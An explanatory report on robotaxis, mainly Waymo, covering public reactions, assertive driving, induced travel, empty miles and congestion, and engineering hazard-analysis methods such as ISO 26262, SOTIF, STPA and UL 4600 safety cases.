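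In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against the federal immigration agency ICE, people covered Waymo cars in graffiti and set some on fire. Unlike in the e-bike incident, the protesters targeted the cars themselves and were not trying to reach a passenger. Brooks had predicted that people would direct their anger at driverless cars as a class, because there is no driver to blame. The San Francisco attacker's complaint fits that prediction well, but the Los Angeles fires fit it less clearly because protesters burn ordinary cars too. More courteous driving would have done little to prevent either attack.

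### More assertive driving

Waymo has responded to its cars' hesitation by making them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). A car stuck behind a parked delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as most people would. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymo downtown after getting stuck behind a double-parked car, but now rides there happily.

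People outside the cars also noticed that Waymo's vehicles had become more assertive. Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo argues that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable. That is plausible at a four-way stop, where hesitation causes confusion, but less so for pedestrians who have got used to more patient cars.

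In the crossing game, assertive driving works by lowering the pedestrian's estimate of y. Soni and Fox explain that a car can avoid being stuck forever if it poses a credible threat, which may be a very small risk of collision. With the numbers used earlier, a car deters the pedestrian if it fails to yield slightly more than once in 100,000 times. But if each of 4,500 cars met 20 people a day who stepped out anyway, that rate would mean nearly one collision a day across the fleet. No company could defend that design. Soni and Fox suggest a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone. Even this requires precise control, and a frightened pedestrian may stumble or step back into another lane.

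### When the test data age

Developers tune their software on recordings of how people behave, and the software then changes that behaviour. Suppose that in the recordings one in 100 people waiting at the kerb steps out before the car begins to yield. If people learn that robotaxis always stop, that figure might rise to five in 100. The cars would then encounter five times as many sudden crossings, but the same software would still pass a test based on the old recordings.

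An update that makes the cars more assertive creates the opposite mismatch. Pedestrians who learned to rely on the patient version may step out in front of a car whose software now predicts that they will wait. A company can update every car within days, but residents have to relearn how the cars behave one encounter at a time, and some of those encounters will be unpleasant. Simulated road users copied from old recordings also behave as if the cars still drove the old way. Developers can address these problems by changing the driving style in small steps and measuring how people behave after each release.

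The size of these effects is still conjecture. Millard-Ball expects assertive crossing to become worthwhile only when there are enough self-driving cars, and robotaxis are still a small share of traffic even in San Francisco. On a street with several lanes, one human driver is enough to make assertive crossing dangerous. If one car in ten is driverless and the cars mix at random, a pedestrian who has to pass in front of two cars will find both driverless only 1 percent of the time. If nine in ten are driverless, that rises to 81 percent. Habits could therefore stay much the same for years and then change quickly, so engineers can't learn much from today's calm crossings about a city full of robotaxis.

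## Will driverless vehicles add traffic and shift costs to cities?

Extra trips and miles driven without passengers add traffic even if the cars never malfunction. Cities bear much of the burden through congestion, slower buses and crowded kerbs.

### Why easier travel means more travel

Economists count a traveller's time as part of the price of a trip:

cost of a trip = money + hours × value of an hour.

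Suppose a half-hour drive costs $4 in energy and wear, and the driver would pay $15 to avoid an hour at the wheel. Counting her time, the trip costs her $11.50. If a driverless car lets her read or doze, and this halves the burden of the time, the cost falls to $7.75. Some trips that weren't worth making become worthwhile, even though the car is no faster. Planners call the extra trips and miles induced travel.

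To estimate how large the effect might be, Mustapha Harb of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues hired chauffeurs to stand in for the software. In their 2018 pilot study, *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area each got 60 free hours of chauffeur service within one week. The chauffeur drove the participant's own car and could run errands in it without the participant. The researchers also tracked participants' travel in the weeks before and after.

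Total vehicle miles rose by 83 percent, from an average of 3,344 in an ordinary week to 6,118. Trips after 6 p.m. rose by 88 percent and trips of more than 20 miles by 91 percent. Chauffeurs driving without passengers accounted for only 21 percent of the extra miles, so most of the increase came from people going to more places or traveling farther.

The study had only 13 volunteers, all car owners, and the novelty of a free chauffeur for a week may have led them to travel more. One retiree said she used hers because she had one, but added that she had taken long trips she had been putting off. Other flaws worked in the opposite direction. Some participants felt guilty about sending a chauffeur out with their dirty laundry, and the chauffeurs were available for only 60 hours a week, less than a real self-driving car would be.

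The larger experiment found a smaller rise of 60 percent in miles driven, among 43 households around Sacramento that had a chauffeur for one or two weeks (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021, *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility*). The researchers chose them from 4,010 households that had answered an earlier travel survey, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

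Empty trips made up over half of the added miles in Sacramento. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022) reports that the number of trips rose by 25 percent and that 85 percent of the added trips carried only the chauffeur. Miles with passengers therefore added less than 30 percentage points to the total. Some of those miles replaced bus and train journeys, since public transport use fell by a larger percentage than any other mode of travel.

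Both experiments imitate a household-owned driverless car. Robotaxi passengers pay a fare for each ride, so they have less reason to take a longer trip on a whim. The 60 and 83 percent figures are better treated as rough forecasts for a future in which people can buy driverless cars than as estimates of Waymo's current effects.

### Cars that circle instead of parking

Owners of driverless cars could also avoid parking charges. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) calculated the cheapest option for an electric car after each of 86,453 weekday trips to downtown San Francisco.

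| Cheapest option | Share of trips | Cost per hour | Extra distance per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park as now, free of charge | 39% | $0 | 0 km |
| Drive to a free street space | 13% | $0.22 | 10.3 km |
| Go home | 8% | $0.20 | 5.0 km |
| Keep driving | 40% | $0.48 | 2.7 km |

Circling is cheap because a slow car covers little distance in an hour. In Millard-Ball's traffic simulation, each waiting car turned onto the slowest available street at every junction. With 4,000 waiting cars, fewer than 15 percent of the number parked downtown at the busiest time, their speed fell below 2 km/h. The cars created a jam without communicating, because joining the slow traffic lowered each car's operating cost.

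Parking would then cost an average of $0.48 a trip instead of $4.66. Millard-Ball estimates the effect on the number of trips from research on how drivers respond to parking prices:

new trips ÷ old trips = (old price ÷ new price)^0.3 = (4.66 ÷ 0.48)^0.3 ≈ 1.98.

That is 98 percent more trips, and the detours in the table bring the total increase in vehicle travel to 106 percent. With other plausible assumptions he gets between 62 and 152 percent.

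This result depends heavily on the formula, which predicts an infinite number of trips if parking becomes free. The formula therefore can't be right for very low prices, and a 90 percent cut is far outside normal experience. The formula also treats all trips alike, although 39 percent already have free parking and would become no cheaper. If only the trips with paid parking responded, the number of trips would rise by about 59 percent. Millard-Ball calls his result an illustration of the likely size and direction of the effect rather than a prediction, and notes that he ignores the limits of road space.

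He also assumes that most of the cars have private owners. Shared fleets would ease the problem, but their passengers wouldn't pay for parking either, and a fleet large enough for rush hour has idle cars at midday.

### How far robotaxis drive empty

Robotaxi companies in California report their mileage every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), divided into empty miles spent waiting or repositioning, empty miles to a pickup, and miles with a passenger. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed Waymo's filings from August 2023 to December 2025 and found that about 54 percent of the 86.3 million miles were driven with a passenger on board. That share rose from 36 percent in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025.

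Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, has figures up to June 2026. Some of the 2026 values are incomplete because of redactions.

| Quarter | Total miles | Waiting or repositioning | To a pickup | With a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 11.2 million | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| October–December 2025 | 24.7 million | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| April–June 2026 | 28.1 million | 26% | 15% | 59% |

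These filings are evidently the source of a claim by Luiza Hatlestad, of the climate group San Diego 350, that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. The total from January 2025 to June 2026 was 121 million miles, 44 percent of them without a passenger. "Nearly half" slightly overstates that share, and it is further off for the latest quarter, when the share was 41 percent.

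Ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without a passenger. Estimates for Uber and Lyft range from about 20 percent in San Francisco to about 50 percent in New York. The San Francisco figure appears to leave out the drive to the pickup, because the researchers couldn't track a car once its driver accepted a ride, so the comparable share for Waymo is the 26 percent it spends waiting or repositioning. On this evidence, robotaxis are not obviously more wasteful than human-driven ride-hailing, and they have no drivers commuting in from outside the city.

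The filings also allow a rough check on Millard-Ball's scenario of circling cars. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 6.3 miles for every hour they spent between rides. A car crawling in a jam caused by circling cars would cover little more than one mile in an hour. Waymo's cars probably drive for part of the wait and park for the rest, which makes sense for a company that wants each car near its next customer.

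### What ride-hailing did to San Francisco

How much traffic a robotaxi ride adds depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise. In spring 2026, the average Waymo ride in California covered 3.9 miles with a passenger and 2.7 miles empty. If the passenger would have driven their own car, the ride adds the 2.7 empty miles. If they would have taken the bus, walked or stayed at home, it adds all 6.7 miles (the parts are rounded). If they would have taken an Uber with a similar share of empty miles, it adds nothing.

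Research on ride-hailing is the best guide to what robotaxi passengers would otherwise do. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which 43 to 61 percent of rides replaced public transport, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. If half of robotaxi rides fell into these categories and the other half replaced private car trips, the average ride would add 4.7 miles of driving.

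Erhardt and colleagues also measured ride-hailing's effect on congestion. For six weeks in 2016, they collected the positions of available Uber and Lyft cars from the companies' systems every few seconds. They compared traffic speeds that autumn with speeds in 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, and used the city's travel model to estimate how much congestion the growth in jobs and population alone would have caused.

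| Change from 2010 to 2016 | Without ride-hailing (estimate) | With ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +7% | +13% |
| Hours of delay | +22% | +62% |
| Average speed | −4% | −13% |

Ride-hailing raised vehicle miles by about 5 percent and delay by a third. Delay grew much more because the extra cars were concentrated on already busy streets, where each additional car slows many others. Stops at the kerb added to the delay. A pickup or drop-off on a major street disrupted the kerb lane for an average of 145 seconds, although getting in or out takes about a minute. Waymo's rides in California now involve roughly 93,000 such stops a day.

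Uber's representatives suggested that more deliveries and tourists could explain the congestion. The travel model can't fully rule this out, but traffic slowed more than expected on the streets and at the times of day with the most ride-hailing, which is hard to explain with tourists. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies outside a dense city with good public transport.

Waymo's effect on congestion is probably still smaller than ride-hailing's was in 2016. Based on its filings, Waymo drove about 309,000 miles a day across all of California in spring 2026. Ride-hailing in 2016 added about 279,000 miles a day in San Francisco alone, after subtracting the car trips it replaced. A fleet several times larger than Waymo's could have a comparable effect. Abdelhalim's figures cover miles but not delay or bus ridership, so measuring the effect on congestion would take a study like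 Erhardt's, with data on where the robotaxis drive and stop.

### How safe must the cars be to make up for extra miles?

Extra travel also reduces the safety benefit, because the number of deaths equals the death rate per mile times the miles driven. If miles rise by 83 percent, the death rate per mile has to fall to 55 percent of its old level (1 ÷ 1.83) to keep the number of deaths the same.

| Case | Rise in miles | Fall in the rate needed to break even |
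|---|---|---|
| Sacramento households | 60% | 38% |
| Robotaxi ride replacing a private car trip | 70% | 41% |
| Bay Area pilot | 83% | 45% |
| Millard-Ball's downtown estimate | 106% | 51% |

Induced travel matters most to the safety case for driverless cars when they are only modestly safer than human drivers. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars have 88 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in the city than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If deaths per mile fell by as much, total deaths would fall 78 percent even with 83 percent more miles driven. But if deaths per mile fell by only 30 percent, the same growth in travel would raise total deaths by 28 percent.

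The calculation wrongly treats all miles as equally dangerous. An empty car has no occupants to injure, and a car in slow traffic rarely kills anyone. On the other hand, a passenger who switches from the bus to a robotaxi was already travelling more safely than a driver, so the switch reduces risk by less.

### Chargers, jobs and neighbourhoods

In San Diego, where Waymo opened its service in September 2026, drivers of electric cars complain that robotaxis fill the public fast chargers. In the Los Angeles Times article *‘They come in droves’*, one man said he had waited an hour, and another said he sometimes waits more than half an hour. A few complaints don't show how common the queues are, but the burden falls mainly on people who can't charge at home. Waymo says it tries to keep its cars from bunching up and builds its own chargers as a service matures. Building chargers may move the problem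 elsewhere, as in Santa Monica, where the city ordered Waymo's charging provider to stop operating overnight after neighbours complained about noise.

There is less evidence on jobs. A union official told San Francisco's supervisors that the livelihoods of 800,000 drivers were at stake, but that figure is the union's count of drivers, not a forecast of lost jobs. Robotaxis provided only a fraction of California's taxi trips in September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, so most of any effect is still to come. New jobs in depots and remote assistance probably won't replace every lost driving job, because a driverless service saves money mainly by paying fewer people per ride.

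It is also hard to tell which neighbourhoods robotaxis serve badly. Waymo reports to the state where trips start and end, where its cars stop away from the kerb and where they charge, but Hatlestad notes that it redacts this information from the public versions of its reports. Her concern that the service leaves out whole neighbourhoods is reasonable, but no one can check it using the public data.

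### What cities could gain

Some of the extra travel is a benefit that driverless vehicles are meant to provide. Retirees' households in Sacramento increased their miles by 121 percent, the most of any group, and older and disabled participants said they had more freedom to travel at night or over long distances. Planners miss this benefit if they count those miles only as traffic. Whether robotaxis provide the same benefit depends partly on wheelchair access. California requires companies in its pilot programme to report how many requests for wheelchair-accessible rides they fail to meet, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

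Shared fleets could also free a lot of land for housing or wider pavements. Millard-Ball cites simulations in which parking demand falls by up to about 90 percent if all driverless cars are shared. Sacramento households drove their other cars 53 percent less while they had the chauffeur, so some might eventually sell one. Ride-hailing is a discouraging precedent, though, because San Francisco had 1.08 cars per household in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016.

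Pooling strangers with similar routes would reduce traffic the most, because one shared car drives fewer miles than two separate ones. The simulations with the largest benefits assume that everyone takes part and that one system coordinates all the rides. But surveys in other places found that people chose the pooled option for only 13 to 20 percent of ride-hailing trips, and on some of those the car picked up nobody else. Removing the driver also makes a private ride cheaper, which weakens the main reason to share one.

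### Why safety standards leave traffic out, and what could address it

Vehicle safety standards deal with the risk that a car will injure someone. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers apply both to the design of a vehicle, so neither addresses congestion, which comes from thousands of vehicles that may each be driving perfectly. No manufacturer controls total traffic. Crash rates also don't show whether traffic has grown, because they divide crashes by miles driven.

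Cities and states therefore need other tools, and the most direct is to charge for road use. Millard-Ball recommends two charges, one for the time a car occupies the street, whether moving or parked, and one for distance. If parking costs $4 an hour and circling costs $0.48, a time charge of $3.52 an hour removes the reason to circle. He also suggests a surcharge on empty cars. At 50 cents per empty mile, the average Waymo ride in California would cost the company about $1.37 more. But a charge on empty miles alone would not reduce traffic from occupied cars, and it would make outlying neighbourhoods, where cars often return empty, less attractive to serve. Harb and colleagues suggest allowances for older, disabled and low-income travellers.

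Companies may lose less from such rules than they fear. In a simulation of San Francisco, making ride-hailing cars park between trips raised passenger demand by 5 percent and revenue by 22 percent (Fakhrmoosavi, 2023). But the model used conventional cars, and more passengers can also mean more traffic.

A city needs to know where the empty miles and long stops occur to set a sensible charge, although sharing that data doesn't itself take cars off the road. Erhardt and colleagues had to collect ride-hailing data from the apps because the companies had not made enough available. The state already receives much of the same kind of data for robotaxis, so it could release totals by street and hour without exposing individual passengers. Companies would still object that competitors could learn where demand is strongest.

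Local permits would give cities the most control, but Californian cities can't issue them. In August 2026 the state approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California (CPUC, 2026). The following month San Diego's council voted unanimously to ask the state for more say over how companies deploy the cars, and to keep charging hubs away from homes and schools. With permits, a city could limit the number of cars downtown or require service in particular districts. A cap would restrain traffic even if companies were willing to pay a charge, but it would lengthen passengers' waits, probably most in the districts furthest from the depots.

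## How do engineers look for hazards before anything has gone wrong?

Engineers can start looking for hazards while a driverless vehicle is still being designed and changes are cheap. A team usually begins with faults in the electronics, then considers situations that a car with no faults might still handle badly, and then examines how the cars, remote agents and managers control one another. Finally, the team has to argue that the vehicle is safe enough to release. These steps overlap, and the team repeats them as the design changes.

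### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in car electronics, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The team describes what the system should do, lists how it could malfunction, and combines each malfunction with driving situations in which it might hurt someone. Guide words prompt the team to consider different kinds of malfunction. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), engineers considered what would happen if each function of driverless vehicles in a depot failed altogether, did more than intended, did less than intended or worked intermittently. They identified eight hazards.

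The team then rates each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales, as described by Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the car is almost never in that situation) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

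If none of the ratings is zero, the team adds up the three numbers. A total of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the level with the strictest requirements. A total below 7 needs only ordinary quality management.

Controllability means how well an average driver can avoid the harm, so its rating changes when there is no driver. Suppose a fault can make a car drift out of its lane, which could kill someone (S3) on roads the car uses all the time (E4). If most drivers could easily correct the drift (C1), the three ratings add up to 8 and the fault gets level B. Without a driver, controllability is rated C3 and the same fault gets level D. Schildbach expects this to happen to most hazards of automated vehicles.

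Other road users may still be able to avoid the harm. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is a complete analysis of a kind that companies rarely publish. The vehicle follows road workers along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h, with nobody on board. The team first assigned level D to the requirement that it stay on the hard shoulder, which would have applied to its perception, control software and steering. They then limited how far the wheels could turn, so that a faulty vehicle would enter the next lane more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react. This lowered the original requirement to level B, and the steering limit took on level D instead. It was a good trade because a reliable steering limit is much easier to build than reliable perception.

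The levels come with targets for random hardware failures. At level D, a dangerous failure should happen no more than ten times in a billion hours. A fleet of 4,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would drive about 20 million hours a year, so a system that just meets the target would fail dangerously about once in five years across the fleet. With 20,000 cars, it would fail nearly once a year. The target applies to each safety goal separately, so a vehicle with many goals could have more failures. Even so, random hardware failures seem to be a small part of the problem, since all eight Waymo recalls concerned situations that the cars handled wrongly.

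The standard has other gaps. It defines harm as physical injury, so a team that considers only the delay from a blocked street would rate its severity S0 and drop it from the analysis, however many cars block streets. It also tends to assume that a faulty system becomes safe when it switches off, which is reasonable for cruise control but not for a system that is the car's only driver. Schildbach expected the 2018 edition to help by treating a system's availability as a separate property. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) adds that manufacturers usually reduce hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks.

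### Failure tables and fault trees

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes two older methods that engineers use to work out how faults could cause a hazard. In one of them, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists how each component can fail and what would happen next. It scores each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it, then combines the scores into a number that helps to decide what to fix first. FMEA is thorough for single parts but makes it easy to overlook combinations of failures.

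In fault tree analysis, the team starts with one bad event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. The team then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the bad event.

Suppose a car misses an obstacle only if its camera and its radar both fail, and each fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if the two sensors share a power supply that fails on one trip in 10,000, the chance of missing the obstacle rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 9,900, and the second sensor adds much less safety than it seemed to. Engineers call the loss of both sensors from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The two sensor failures together form a cut set, and the power supply failure is a cut set by itself.

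The same reasoning applies to a fleet. A robotaxi stays stuck in a fire engine's way only if remote assistance doesn't help, the hotline for first responders doesn't answer and no field team arrives. A team that treated these failures as independent would calculate a very small probability of all three happening together. In the San Francisco blackout, one surge of requests delayed both remote assistance and the hotline, and a field team would have had to drive through the same dark streets, so the power cut alone was nearly enough to cause all three failures.

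Duplicating software is weak protection against common-cause failures. Schildbach cites research showing that independent teams who write the same program are likely to make the same errors. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault tree for a software fault should treat all 4,488 Waymo cars as a single component.

### SOTIF: hazards in a car with no fault

No component is known to have broken when a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. Koopman and Widen explain that it deals with incomplete requirements and with technical limits, such as the range of a sensor. Either weakness can stay harmless until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, makes it cause dangerous behaviour.

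SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas. The Waymo examples below are placed by what the company appears to have known at the time.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Poles in an alley, after a successful repair | Freeway construction zones, after April 2026 |
| **Unknown** | Odd scenes that nobody has considered and the car handles well | A pickup truck on tow at an angle, before December 2023 |

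Engineers try to shrink the area of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. The team first has to discover a scenario by analysis, simulation or driving. It can then make the scenario safe by changing the software, or avoid it by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo discovered the problem with the towed pickup by hitting the truck twice, and SOTIF is meant to find such problems earlier.

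A scenario known to be safe can also become hazardous. Waymo presumably considered a stopped school bus a known safe scenario until the August 2025 release made it hazardous. Developers therefore have to recheck known safe scenarios after every important update. Fleet growth can have the same effect, because a short queue for remote assistance is harmless with a hundred cars in service but not with thousands.

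Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 relies on developers being able to write a sufficiently complete specification before deployment. They also think the standard concentrates on crashes, so a team using it could study why a car hits a fire engine but neglect why it blocks one. The standard's four areas don't help a team measure progress either, because the team can't count scenarios it hasn't thought of.

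### STPA: working through one command

Components that all work correctly can still interact unsafely. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that this is the premise of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, may give an unsafe command or lack the feedback needed to give a safe one.

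*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) summarises the steps from the method's handbook. The team chooses the losses it wants to prevent, defines the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe commands and works out what could cause each one. The example below applies these steps to one command in a robotaxi service, "remote agent confirms that the car may proceed".

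STPA can cover any loss that matters to the people affected. Death and injury are the obvious ones, but a loss can also be an emergency crew arriving late or even damage to a company's reputation. This makes a blocked ambulance easier to include in STPA than under ISO 26262.

**Hazards.** The car moves into a space where it could hit someone, or it stands where it blocks other people.

In the control structure, managers decide how many agents are on duty and when to suspend the service. The agents answer questions from the cars, and each car's driving system controls its steering and brakes. Commands go down this hierarchy and feedback goes up. An agent needs a clear view of the scene, and the managers need to know how long the cars are waiting.

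*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways a command can be unsafe: it can be missing, harmful when given, badly timed, or wrong in its duration. For this command, the analysis might produce the following table.

| Confirmation is | When this is dangerous | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car is waiting in front of a fire station | Lost connection, or an agent who can't make sense of the scene |
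| Given wrongly | Children are still getting off a school bus | Poor view, unclear question or haste |
| Given too late | The car has blocked a junction in the meantime, or a pedestrian has stepped out since the agent looked | Too few agents, slow connection or a complicated scene |
| Withdrawn too soon | The car is halfway across a junction | An agent who has second thoughts, or software that treats a lost connection as a "no" |

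The team now looks for ways to prevent each error. A wrong confirmation sent a car past a school bus in Austin in January 2026. Requiring a second agent's approval would guard against this, but the extra wait would make a late confirmation more likely. To prevent early withdrawal, the team could require a car that has entered a junction to finish crossing unless something is in its way. In May 2026, a Waymo car apparently made the same error with a different command when it dropped a police officer's order to stop.

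The late confirmation takes longer to trace. The agents may all be busy because many cars have met the same unfamiliar situation and asked for help at once. A power cut could cause this, since it can darken traffic signals across a whole city, and cars ask for confirmation at dark signals. The team then has to work out how many agents the company would need if every car in its largest city asked for help within the same few minutes.

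The service would probably need more agents than any company would keep on duty, so the team has to look for other requirements. It could let the cars cross dark junctions without asking an agent, or make them wait at the kerb instead of in a lane. It could also require managers to suspend the service once the average wait exceeds, say, 30 seconds, though this works only if somebody is measuring the wait.

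This example relies on hindsight. Anyone who has read about December 2025 knows which cause to pursue, and the example leaves out all the dead ends. A team working in advance would have had to examine dozens of commands, each with several possible causes. It might have written "agent busy", recommended hiring a few more agents and moved on to the next row. Waymo could also have done a similar analysis and judged a city-wide outage too unlikely to plan for.

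There is better evidence that the problem was foreseeable. In 2024, more than a year before the blackout, Koopman and Widen discussed a group of robotaxis that had stalled, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the phone network. They asked what would happen if a disaster such as an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. But they were reasoning from an earlier incident, so their foresight doesn't prove that STPA would have found the same problem.

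### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each, so every method covered all three systems. The students had two hours of training per method and two hours for each analysis.

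| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the proportion of existing items that a method finds. But the three figures add up to 100 percent, so they seem to be shares of everything the students wrote down, with duplicates either counted twice or absent. Groups using STPA reported about 36 percent more requirements than groups using FMEA, but we can't tell from these figures how many requirements all three methods missed.

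STPA also took longer, so it produced only about a tenth more per minute than FMEA. But the STPA sessions nearly filled the two hours allowed, so those groups might have found more with extra time. The students had little experience with safety analysis, and professionals who have used FMEA for years might get different results.

Heikkilä and colleagues studied a system closer to a robotaxi service, a fleet of driverless container carriers that share roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry that looks for deviations from the design with guide words such as "more" and "late". Both analyses took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios, though the comparison was only qualitative. The clearest difference was that HAZOP assumes the intended design is safe, while STPA can also identify hazards in a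 system that does exactly what its designers wanted. With STPA, the team also had to consider whether anyone would find out that a command had failed.

Raw counts of hazards can mislead because they depend on how finely a team divides the hazards. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, applied STPA to a fully automated car at Continental, a German supplier. They listed 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe commands and 129 unsafe scenarios, but had no other method to compare these figures with. One hazard on their list is that the car "receives wrong environmental model data", which is closer to a cause inside the system than to a hazard on the road. A team following the STPA handbook would leave such details for a later step.

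The best result outside the laboratory comes from Google. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers there spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects and judged that catching them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging because overloaded servers resemble an overloaded help desk. But the engineers made that judgement after the incidents, so they had the benefit of hindsight, as in the example above.

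STPA seems worth adding, particularly for software and human operators, but the evidence doesn't justify dropping the older methods. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) compares the four methods for automatic emergency brakes and discusses combining them. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues also combine methods at Continental, where the first results of STPA feed into the ISO 26262 ratings. This makes sense because STPA has no ratings of its own, and a team with 129 unsafe scenarios has to decide which to deal with first.

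### The safety case and UL 4600

The developer then uses the tables, diagrams and test results from these analyses as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the car crosses junctions safely", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

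One of the narrower claims in a safety case might be that a remote agent answers within ten seconds when a car requests help with an unlit traffic signal. Response times recorded with a fleet of 100 cars would support that claim for a fleet of that size, but not for 800 cars in a blackout. A careful safety case would therefore state the largest number of simultaneous requests for which the claim holds. If someone had monitored the number of requests, such a limit would have given Waymo a reason to review its confirmation check as its fleet grew.

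UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. According to Koopman and Widen, it differs from the ISO standards in defining loss to include damage to property and the environment as well as injuries. It also highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, which addresses the habit of treating hazards one by one. Most usefully, it contains long lists of prompts, or topics for the developer to consider, including exceptional conditions in the places where the car will drive, so a new team can learn from problems that others have already met.

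The developer still decides what "acceptable" means and could define it loosely, so UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case. An assessor with no stake in the launch date can challenge weak evidence and notice when a claim depends on a small fleet. But the assessment is limited by the assessor's access and knowledge, and a well-argued safety case can still omit a hazard that neither the developer nor the assessor has thought of.

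Safety cases also go out of date. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where safety specialists discussed this problem. New field data, software updates and new driving areas can all weaken an argument that was sound when written. Reviewing the argument by hand is slow and expensive, and companies have no common format to make automatic checks easy. Waymo's August 2025 release reached most of the fleet within about a month, so a review that takes longer would approve software already on the road.

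### Imagination, boundaries and completeness

Guide words and prompts help people see where to look, but people still have to think of the danger. Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds to agree on the hazards of a vehicle that never exceeds 12 km/h, and they warn that relying on expert knowledge alone could mean missing scenarios. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) proposes a more systematic way to search for the same vehicle's hazards. They note that a computer can generate a long list of combinations this way, but somebody then has to judge each one. The list would be enormous for a robotaxi in a city.

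A team can also miss a hazard by drawing the system's boundary in the wrong place. If the team defines the system as one car, its analysis won't include a queue of 800 cars. Heikkilä and colleagues report that the STPA handbook suggests including the parts that the designers control. For a robotaxi company, these would be the cars, the software, the agents and the depots. The power grid and the phone network would be outside the boundary, so the team must remember to treat their failure as a condition the system has to survive. Nobody controls the whole system when cars from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox meet at a junction where the traffic lights are out. Each company's analysis could be sound and the cars could still block each other.

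The system being analysed should also include the company's own management. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. A fault tree of the car's sensors would not include that cause, but an STPA diagram could if the analysts were willing to put their own managers in it.

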